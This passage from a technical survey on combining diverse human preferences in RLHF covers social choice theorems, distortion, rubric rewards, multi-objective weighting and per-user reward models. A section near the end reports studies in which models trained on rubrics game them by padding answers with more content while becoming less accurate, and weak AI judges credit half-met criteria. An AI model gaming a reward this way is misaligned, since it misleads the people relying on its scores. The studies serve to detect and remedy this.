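An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi also leads to weighted sums. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states the theorem with two assumptions. The first is that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the second is that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem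 doesn't determine the weights, and it requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. In the college-aid example, grant information has the higher weighted sum if one unit of a low-income student's utility counts for more than 0.4 units of a high-income student's.

Max-min violates the independence axiom. It ranks giving grant information with probability 1/11, and the other answer otherwise, above always giving either answer. The expected reward of a mixture always lies between the rewards of its parts, so no single reward function can express the max-min goal in this example.

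One can instead build some concern for fairness into the reward of each answer. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study this family of rules:

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) × log(average over users of exp(α × rᵢ))

Here rᵢ is user i's reward for the answer. The rule approaches the plain average as α approaches 0 and the lowest reward of any user as α falls towards −∞, so lower values give more weight to users who get little. At α = −1, however, the other content scores 0.70 and the grant information only 0.22. The grant information scores low because it leaves 80% of students with nothing, and because the rule treats the low-income students' reward of 10 as hardly better than a 2 or 3. A moderately egalitarian rule can thus favour the majority's answer, so a developer can't assume that making the rule more egalitarian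 will help a particular minority.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the aggregation loss can be in any population. They divide the highest average utility that a single policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. Any limit on the KL divergence from the reference model applies to both policies. For the one population in the college-aid example, the ratio is 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. Because the benchmark is also a single policy for everyone, distortion doesn't include the loss from giving everyone a shared answer.

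Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers a to b) = σ(k × (u(a) − u(b)))

A larger k means more predictable choices, which make learning harder when the population is divided. (The paper calls this number β, but this report already uses β for the coefficient of the KL penalty.)

Dividing the college-aid utilities by 10 shows why. The preferred answer is then worth 0.1 to a high-income student and 1 to a low-income student. At k = 1, high-income students have so little at stake that they pick the grant information almost half the time, while low-income students pick it 73% of the time. The grant information wins 52.6% of all comparisons at k = 1, 50.1% at k = 5, and only 41.5% at k = 10. Noisy choices contain information about how much people care, but that information disappears when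 everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about k/2 when k is large. The proof uses a population in which every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, although one answer has a much higher average utility than the others. Comparisons can't reveal which answer that is, so the method has to guess. The college-aid example comes close to this worst case at k = 5, where the lower limit is 2.53. There the vote is almost even, while the grant information is worth 2.5 times as much.

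*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that reaches this limit exactly. It treats training as a game between two policies, without fitting a reward. Each policy produces an answer, and the preferred answer wins. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average over users, against every other permitted policy. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

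| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At k = 5, Nash learning is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least 39% of the best possible average utility, while RLHF is guaranteed only 16%. Without a KL limit, the true distortion of RLHF is at least about k for large k, which is at least twice that of Nash learning.

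The methods differ in which rivals an answer has to beat. Nash learning compares a policy with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. If the policy wins half of its comparisons with that rival, its utility can't be too far below the rival's. RLHF ranks answers by Borda count, which measures how well each answer does against a typical rival. A high score shows that the winner isn't much worse than a typical answer, and a second step has to relate typical answers to the best one. Each step can lose a factor of about k/2, so the upper limit for RLHF is the square of the one for Nash learning.

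A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose k is 10, and one user in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The average utility of A is about 500 times that of B. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats it slightly more often (0.025% of the time versus 0.022%) because a few users strongly prefer B. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward will be higher for B than for A.

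This does no harm as long as the policy can give C. But if the reference model almost never gives C, the KL limit makes C practically unavailable, and RLHF leads to B. Nash learning would lead to A, because A wins 73% of its rare comparisons with B. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k in cases like this. If the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, the distortion can be infinite for a given k.

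These are worst cases, and the exponential case requires comparison data very different from what the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the reference model. Nash learning doesn't solve the original college-aid example either. When every student reliably picks the answer they prefer, the other content wins 80% of comparisons, so Nash learning also selects it.

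### What a method needs to know about its annotators

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to remove the aggregation loss. Shirali and colleagues prove that such data don't determine how answers rank by average reward, even if people choose noisily. They then ask how much a developer would need to know about the annotators.

Pairs of judgements from the same person are enough to improve DPO slightly, because they help distinguish firm disagreement between people from noise. Shirali and colleagues use these pairs to estimate how much people's rewards vary, and correct the DPO loss accordingly. The correction is approximate, so it still doesn't guarantee the policy with the highest average reward.

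A consistent method, meaning one that finds this policy given enough data, is possible if every type of user judges every pair. The method keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. Suppose there are two equally common types, and answer a has a reward 3 higher than b for one type and 1 lower for the other. The types agree on a 25.6% of the time and on b 3.5% of the time, so the odds in favor of a among these agreements are 7.39, or e². Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives 1, the average difference in reward.

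The drawback is that 71% of the data in this example go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. In the original college-aid example, where the two groups never agree, no training data would remain. The alternative is to fit a reward model to each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the comparisons before training. This uses all the data but requires a separate reward model for every type.

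In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The consistent method agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for standard DPO. The simulation redrew each type's choice until all three agreed, which real annotators couldn't do, so the experiment doesn't show how much data the method would need in practice.

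### Majority cycles

A rule that follows the majority on every pair of answers may not produce a ranking. Suppose a nurse, a patient and a relative who cares for the patient each rank three answers to the potassium question.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Clinical answer | List of next steps | Plain explanation |
| Patient | Plain explanation | Clinical answer | List of next steps |
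| Relative | List of next steps | Plain explanation | Clinical answer |

Two of the three people prefer the clinical answer to the list, two prefer the list to the plain explanation, and two prefer the plain explanation to the clinical answer. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that models such as Bradley–Terry impose transitivity on feedback that may not have it. The best fit to these preferences gives all three answers the same reward, so with real data the highest-scoring answer would depend on sampling noise.

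*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a paper on voting methods for alignment, describes a simulation of this problem in which preferences over colours formed a cycle. RLHF produced a policy that always named one arbitrary colour. In the potassium example, Nash learning without a KL penalty would give each answer a third of the time. No other policy beats that mixture more than half the time, but each user gets their last choice in a third of cases.

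Cycles are one example of a general limit. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can always combine people's rankings into one transitive ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's rankings of that pair, and not always copy the same person's ranking. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem and Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights to RLHF. Sen showed that a rule that accepts every combination of preferences and follows unanimous ones can't also guarantee two people the final say on even one matter each.

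Neither theorem makes a compromise impossible. The Borda count avoids Arrow's conclusion by letting other answers affect the ranking of a pair, Nash learning by choosing a mixture instead of a ranking, and a weighted sum of utilities by using the strength of preferences. Each method has a drawback. The Borda count's ranking can depend on how often each option appears in comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated this effect using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often the options appeared altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

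### Users who discount the future differently

A weighted sum of utilities causes another problem when a system plans ahead for people with different discount factors. Pitis's example is someone who divides their time between work and play, but the same mathematics applies to a household robot that serves two people.

Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives 1.0 for playing forever, 3.0 for working forever, and 3.2 for playing one day and then working forever. Playing for two days before working is worth 3.18, so the best plan is to play for only one day. But if the system uses the same weights each day, it faces the same choice each day and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of these plans.

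Let W and P be the future totals for work and play, counted from tomorrow. Under today's plan, the future is worth 0.9W + 0.5P. A system that starts afresh tomorrow values it at W + P, and can therefore choose differently. To stick to the plan, the system must multiply the weight on work by 0.9 and the weight on play by 0.5 after every step. If the weights start equal, after ten steps the weight on work is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times the weight on play.

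The right reward for a day of play therefore depends on how many days have passed, so no fixed Markov reward on the original states can express the sum. Pitis proves more generally that if discount factors may differ, no combined preference can at once satisfy the axioms of expected utility, stay consistent over time, be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and let every person's preferences count. This conflict does not arise when all the discount factors are equal.

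As with the robot in the two corridors, extra memory restores a Markov reward, and one number per person is enough to track the changing weights. This makes the plan consistent but not fair, because after ten steps the less patient person has almost no influence, even if they still care about the present as much as they did at the start. Pitis suggests gradually mixing the original weights back in, which gives later preferences some influence but makes the plan slightly inconsistent. None of this affects a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it could matter for one that carries out long tasks for a team.

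### Choosing a rule openly

The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their preferences. It also covers whose preferences to include and what kind of feedback to collect.

An unexamined rule for combining people's preferences into one reward can fail basic tests. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) consider two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone ranks one answer above another, the reward must too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the rule must choose it. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the Bradley–Terry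 model fails both tests. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so does every rule that fits such rewards by minimizing a loss from a broad class.

A reward computed as a weighted sum of features can contradict a unanimous preference, even though the Borda count never does. The Borda-count theorem assumes that the reward can take any value for each answer, but a weighted sum has only a few adjustable weights, which are fitted to all the comparisons together. If two answers have nearly identical features, their comparison hardly affects the total loss, so the weights that best fit the other comparisons may put the two in the wrong order.

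Better rules exist, at least for small problems. For this setting, Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that satisfies both tests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that fails the tests less often than the Bradley–Terry model on simulated and real preferences, but finding an efficient version for large numbers of answers remains an open problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions reweighting the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss as a repair for another weakness, in which adding near-copies of an answer changes the result.

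A published rule is also easier to exploit. Park and colleagues address this by having labelers report a probability for each answer and charging them an amount that depends on the reports, so that honest reporting is in their interest. The scheme assumes that labelers weigh this charge against how close the combined opinion is to their own, which contractors may not do.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, object that voting and RLHF differ in important ways, so well-known theorems about voting may not mean the same thing for RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise holds that classical social choice misses distinctive aspects of alignment. Voters in an election choose from a fixed list of candidates and live with the result, whereas labelers see only a sample of the possible answers and many will never use the system. The reward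 model also has to generalize to prompts that nobody judged. Even a unanimous vote among InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors would be weak evidence that all its users agreed.

This objection is a good reason not to copy a voting rule from elections and assume its guarantees still hold, but it is a weaker reason not to choose a rule openly. Dai and Fleisig themselves adapt the standard requirements of social choice theory into tools for analysing RLHF. A college-aid company that stated its rule would at least have to decide how much a low-income student's need should count against a high-income student's mild preference.

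## Rewards that change with the situation or with stated criteria

Suppose a company has a separate reward function r_u(x, y) for each user u. It can combine them into one function, r(x, y, u), that looks up the user and applies that user's reward. Fixing u gives back the separate functions, so "many rewards" and "one reward with an extra input" describe the same thing. The trouble with a pooled reward is that it lacks this input, which a developer can add while keeping a single reward function.

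In the college-aid example, the reward can favour the answer each group prefers if it takes the student's income group as an input. The average utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so both the loss from poor aggregation and the loss from a shared answer disappear. The policy must also receive the income group, or the best average it can reach is still 2.0.

The company also no longer has to weigh one group's utility against the other's, because it only compares answers for the same student. But it has to weigh them again if the chatbot can't tell which group a student belongs to. If a student has a low income with probability p, grant information is worth 10p on average and the other content is worth 1 − p, so the chatbot should mention the grant whenever p is above 1/11. If grant information were worth 1 to low-income students instead of 10, the threshold would be 1/2.

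A user's name is a poor input to a reward model because it gives no information about a new user's preferences. One alternative is to infer preferences from a user's past choices. Otherwise, someone has to state the situation, written criteria, or weights on a few objectives.

### Instructions and described situations

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as an incomplete statement of what the user intends. A context z, such as "the user is a nurse", fills in some of what is missing. The utility of answer y to prompt x is the average over the contexts the prompt could have come from:

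u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) × u(x, z, y)

A reward model can go wrong by misjudging the answers in a given context or by misjudging which contexts are likely. Let Δ(z) be the true difference in utility between two answers in context z, and mark the model's estimates with a hat. The error in the overall difference is then at most

Σ p(z | x) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The left-hand sum is the error in judging, and the right-hand sum is the error in inferring the context.

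For a randomly chosen student, the true advantage of grant information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Suppose a reward model puts the advantage for low-income students at 8 instead of 10, and the share of students with low incomes at 10% instead of 20%. Its estimate is then 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so it scores the wrong answer higher. The judging error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the inference error is 8 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, which add up to the total error of 1.3. Correcting only the advantage for low-income students would raise the estimate to 0.1, while correcting only their share would raise it to 0.8.

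A more specific context makes it easier to judge which answer is better, but the context itself becomes harder to infer. At the extreme, a context could state the preferred answer, and inferring that context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that there is a useful middle ground, where a single context is enough to decide many comparisons.

To test judging on its own, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses which answer is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and the context determines which is better. The context is a short criterion in one version of the data and a description of the user's scenario in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on part of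 the data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the models were given the context.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

Without the context, every model was right about half the time, as the design of the data guarantees. The scores above 95% overstate the fine-tuned model's ability, because it had trained on examples of the same kind and Pitis and colleagues made the preferences easy to judge once the context was known. Multifaceted Bench, which another team built, is a fairer test, and fine-tuning raised the score on it by about 11 points.

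Inferring the context seems to be the harder part of the problem. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on 1,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The model correctly predicted 77.2% of the choices without a context and 78.1% with one that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two answers. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had picked before it wrote the context, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of that rise must come from contexts that revealed the choice, so the true benefit of knowing the context lies between these two gains.

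Reward models also sometimes fail to use the context they are given. When instructed to give high scores to bad answers, the 7B model still matched Chatbot Arena users' original choices 64.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 51.8% afterwards. A model that followed the instruction would have matched them far less than half the time.

Later tests found similar weaknesses. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with profiles of made-up users, each containing about 200 statements of values based on the World Values Survey and four statements about style. The best model chose the response that suited the user 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with the full profile. Given only the relevant statements, the best models scored above 99%. That score partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1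 had judged perfectly when given only those statements. Still, the models evidently had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. When a user's values favoured one response and their style preferences favoured the other, the models tended to follow the style preferences.

Stating a need in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected sets of four responses in different styles and had language models write prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of pairs right, and the highest score for picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. So a chatbot trained with such a reward model may still give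 the answer meant for a patient to a nurse who says "I'm a nurse, keep it short".

### Written criteria

A rubric for one prompt is a more detailed kind of context. The patient's rubric for the potassium question gave 5 points for the normal range, 5 for saying when to seek care and −2 for unexplained jargon. A nurse's rubric might give 5 points for the range, 5 for the next clinical step and −2 for running past two lines. Here are the scores of two answers that both include the range, as shares of the positive points:

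| Answer | Patient's rubric | Nurse's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines of jargon with the next clinical step | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer plain explanation that says when to seek care | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Both columns use the same rule for adding up points and differ only in their criteria. Those criteria could come from a user, an outside expert or a developer with published rules for its model.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a single overall rating. One rubric, for a case of dangerously acidic blood, gives 5 points for the right formula for the total dose of bicarbonate, 5 for recommending a much smaller dose over the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why correcting everything at once is risky. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and tested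 it on 1,000 others. When a rubric was used, an AI judge read it and then gave one overall rating.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

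A rubric without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer without a rubric, and combining the two added roughly another 4 points. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it probably favours models trained on them. In a related comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the specific requirements that a generic list leaves out. A pooled reward similarly doesn't account for who is asking.

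A developer may prefer to write one instruction that covers many prompts. *RewardAnything*, a reward model from Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), takes a written principle, a prompt and several responses, reasons about them, and ranks the responses. The researchers trained it with 150 principles and tested it on 50 new ones. It ordered 81.9% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 67.4% for a version trained and tested without the principles. Four AI judges determined the correct order by consensus, and the researchers kept only the rankings that two human annotators accepted. In a separate test, the principles that worked best had structured rules and clear priorities, such as putting accuracy before style.

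A reward that adds up points can easily obscure which criteria matter most. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that responses meeting quite different criteria can earn the same total. The total can also rank a worse response above a better one. Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3 in the version of their method that adds up points. An answer that misses an essential point but meets four optional ones therefore earns 1.2, while an answer that meets only the essential one earns 1.0.

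### Weights over several objectives

The rubric reward in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. Developers can combine whole reward models in the same way:

r_w(x, y) = Σ w_k r_k(x, y)

Here r_k is the reward for objective k, such as clinical precision or plain language, and the weights w_k are at least 0 and add up to 1. The nurse might give precision a weight of 0.9, and the patient might give it 0.2. The extra input is then the list of weights, which is much shorter than a profile or a rubric.

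Training a separate policy for each set of weights would serve every user, but the compute required grows quickly as sets are added. A single policy can instead take the weights as part of its input. Each training step draws a set of weights at random, gives it to the policy along with the prompt, and scores the response with r_w. The policy can then learn how its answers should change with the weights, including for combinations not used in training.

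Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a separate model for each objective, all from the same starting model, and then average the models' parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the models trained for precision and for plain language, a user who weights those objectives 0.9 and 0.1 could get the model with parameters 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂. The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the separate models' scores. It isn't obvious that this should hold, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. It did hold in their experiments, and Rame and colleagues credit the shared starting model, which keeps the parameters close together.

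They trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA to summarize text, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared averaging with separate training for each weighting of the rewards by measuring how far the achievable combinations of the two rewards fell short of an ideal point. Lower scores are better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles, slightly worse than the 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, slightly better than 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, whereas separate training needs one for every weighting.

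One can also combine the policies' probabilities instead of their parameters. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show that for given weights the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × π₂(y | x)^w₂ × …

where π_k is the best policy for objective k alone. This follows from the exact solution under a KL penalty. Each π_k is proportional to π_ref × exp(r_k/β), so the product is proportional to π_ref × exp(r_w/β), because the weights add up to 1. Suppose the policy trained for precision gives the clinical answer 90% of the time (odds of 9) and the one trained for plain language gives it 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). With equal weights, the combined odds are √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, so the clinical answer appears 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on precision, it appears 81% of the time. Computing these odds requires every policy's probabilities, whereas averaging the parameters leaves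 a single model to run.

### A balanced answer that no weights select

Suppose a relative who cares for the patient needs an answer that is both reasonably precise and reasonably plain. There are three candidates:

| Answer | Precision | Plain language | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

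Here w is the weight on precision. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme answers always beats the balanced one, and the relative can't get the answer they want by adjusting the weights. If the balanced answer scored 0.6 on both objectives, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. In general, a weighted sum can't select an answer if some random mixture of the others has a higher average on every objective. With a KL penalty, the model can still give the balanced answer if the reference model often gives it, but training still shifts the odds towards one of the extremes.

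Max-min training doesn't help here if it uses expected rewards, as it does in *MaxMin-RLHF* and in the version that Wang and colleagues study. A coin flip between the clinical and the plain answer averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than 0.4, but whichever answer the relative gets will fail on one objective.

The solution is to take the minimum separately for each answer, as in the last column. This is still a single reward function, but it requires someone to put precision and plain language on a common scale. Rewarded soups also lose their optimality guarantee, because the result from Rame and colleagues covers only users whose reward is a weighted sum.

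### What people have to state

All of these methods require people to put something into words or numbers. To describe a situation, a user has to know which facts about it matter. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask about it and may not realize that family income is relevant to the question. The company would have to know that income matters and ask the student for it. To set weights, a user has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another, and someone else has usually chosen the objectives. Most people have never thought about how much precision they would give up for plainer language.

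A rubric's writer has to list what a good answer contains and anticipate what could go wrong. A quality that the rubric doesn't mention has a weight of zero, so training will favor answers that lack it if they score even slightly higher.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from mistakes by the AI judge that applies the rubric. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger AI models check the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge commonly gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

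Training with the strong judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the criteria rewarded including particular content, and a model can meet such criteria by writing more.

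*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations. Training raised the rubric score and made the answers four times as long, and one answer advised going to an emergency department only after 2,000 characters. Two AI judges from different model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. Both studies relied on AI judges for the overall verdicts, and patients might judge the longer answers differently.

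Some remedies make a faulty rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, and proposes repairing the rubric before training begins. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some aspects of quality fell as the total rose. They compare responses separately on each aspect so that the aspects with the most criteria don't dominate. To find missing criteria, they look for qualities that affect overall preference judgements but don't appear in the rubric. This helps when nobody can list everything that matters, but it again makes the reward depend on whose overall judgements the developer uses.

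## Learning a reward for each user

People who can't describe what they want in an answer can often say which of two answers they prefer. With enough of these comparisons, a developer could fit a separate reward model to each person, but users don't supply enough. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and participants in the PRISM dataset had only about five conversations each.

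Methods that learn a per-user reward assume that people differ in a limited number of ways. If a method has learned from a thousand people that some prefer formal answers and others casual ones, a few choices by a new user may be enough to tell which style that user prefers.

### Shared features and user weights

The most common design describes each response by a short list of features, φ(x, y), which is the same for all users. Each user u has a list of weights, λ_u, one for each feature:

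r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y) = λ_u1 φ₁(x, y) + λ_u2 φ₂(x, y) + …

This resembles the weighted sum of objectives that a user can set by hand, but training finds both the features and the weights, so nobody has to name the objectives or specify how much each one matters.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) built such a model from a language model with 2 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a list of features (32 in the main version) instead of a single reward. Each additional user then requires only 32 numbers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed nearly the same design in *LoRe* at about the same time, as did Shenfeld and colleagues, who call the approach reward factorization.

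The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person, though an anonymous code is enough. For each comparison by user u, the loss is

−log σ(λ_u · (φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected)))

This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a different reward for each person. Training adjusts the shared network and everyone's weights together to minimize the loss over all comparisons.

The learned features have no names. If a feature doubles and everyone's weight on it halves, every reward stays the same, so both versions fit the data equally well. Mixing several features together and adjusting the weights to match also leaves every reward unchanged. A developer may find that one of the 32 numbers goes up with formality, but the method doesn't guarantee that any feature measures only formality.

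### Two users who cancel out

Suppose formality is the only feature, with a value of +1 for a formal reply and −1 for a casual one. Ana's weight is +2 and Ben's is −2.

| | Reward for formal reply | Reward for casual reply | Chance of choosing formal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −2 | σ(4) = 0.982 |
| Ben | −2 | 2 | σ(−4) = 0.018 |
| Pooled | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If both supply the same number of comparisons, the formal reply wins half of them, so a pooled reward model gives the two replies the same reward.

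The per-user rewards lead to much better policies. If the reference model gives each reply half the time and the KL penalty has β = 1, the best policy for Ana gives her the formal reply 98.2% of the time, and the best policy for Ben gives him the casual one just as often. Under the pooled reward, the best policy gives each of them the reply they prefer only half the time.

This example also shows why the features must come from data that identifies the raters. Pooled training does not reward a model for tracking formality when preferences about it cancel out. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary pooled reward model and then refitted only its last layer to each new user. This did no better than the pooled model without refitting.

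### Estimating a new user's weights

For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options from a weighted sum. It is fast, and the fit can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum of the loss.

Suppose a new user, Chloe, compares formal replies with casual ones and chooses the formal reply every time. As with a pooled reward when one answer always wins, the fit needs a penalty on large values. With a penalty of λ²/2, the estimates are:

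| Formal replies chosen | Estimated weight | Predicted chance of choosing the next formal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 of 1 | 0.52 | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.88 | 85% |
| 10 of 10 | 1.32 | 93% |

So a few choices are enough to find the direction of her preference, but finding its strength takes longer. If the developer knew that everyone was like either Ana or Ben, and that the two types were equally common, a single formal choice would raise the predicted chance from 50% to about 96.5%. Strong assumptions about the population reduce the number of comparisons needed, but they cause errors for anyone who doesn't fit them.

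What Chloe compares matters as much as how many comparisons she makes. Let length be a second feature, and suppose she sees two formal replies, one long (+1) and one short (−1). The difference in reward is

λ_formality × (1 − 1) + λ_length × (1 − (−1)) = 2 × λ_length

Her weight on formality has canceled out. After a hundred such comparisons, the model might predict very well whether she wants a long reply, but its estimate of her weight on formality would still be 0.

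Two features that always change together also cause a problem. Suppose the formal reply is always the longer one. The difference in reward is then 2 × (λ_formality + λ_length), so the comparisons reveal only the sum of the two weights. Someone who cares only about formality and someone who cares only about length would make the same choices, so we couldn't use those choices to predict which of them would prefer a short formal reply to a long casual one.

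One remedy is to choose the comparisons deliberately. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes this for robots that learn a weighted-sum reward from people. The robot looks for statistical patterns in the teaching data that suggest which features are still undetermined, then asks questions that direct the person's attention to those features. A chatbot could similarly show Chloe two replies of equal length, one formal and one casual.

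### Other ways to share what users have in common

The main alternatives differ in what they estimate for each user, and so in which users they can represent.

| Approach | Where a user's reward comes from | What the method needs to find for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | A weighted sum of learned features | Weights, positive or negative |
| LoRe | A weighted average of learned rewards | Weights of at least 0 that add up to 1 |
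| Clusters | The reward of the user's group | The group |
| Ideal points | How close a response is to the user's ideal | The ideal's position |
| Latent variables | A network that takes a code for the user | The code |
| Variational factorization | A weighted average of learned rewards | A range of plausible positions, which determines the weights |
| Text summaries | A reward model that reads a description of the user | The description |
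| In-context adaptation | A network that reads the user's earlier choices | Nothing beyond those choices |

Bose and colleagues take the idea for LoRe from recommender systems. Users' rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible response to each prompt. Almost every cell is empty, but if every row is a combination of a few basic rows, a small number of entries can determine the rest. The table would be far too large to store, so LoRe uses a network to compute the rewards in the basic rows.

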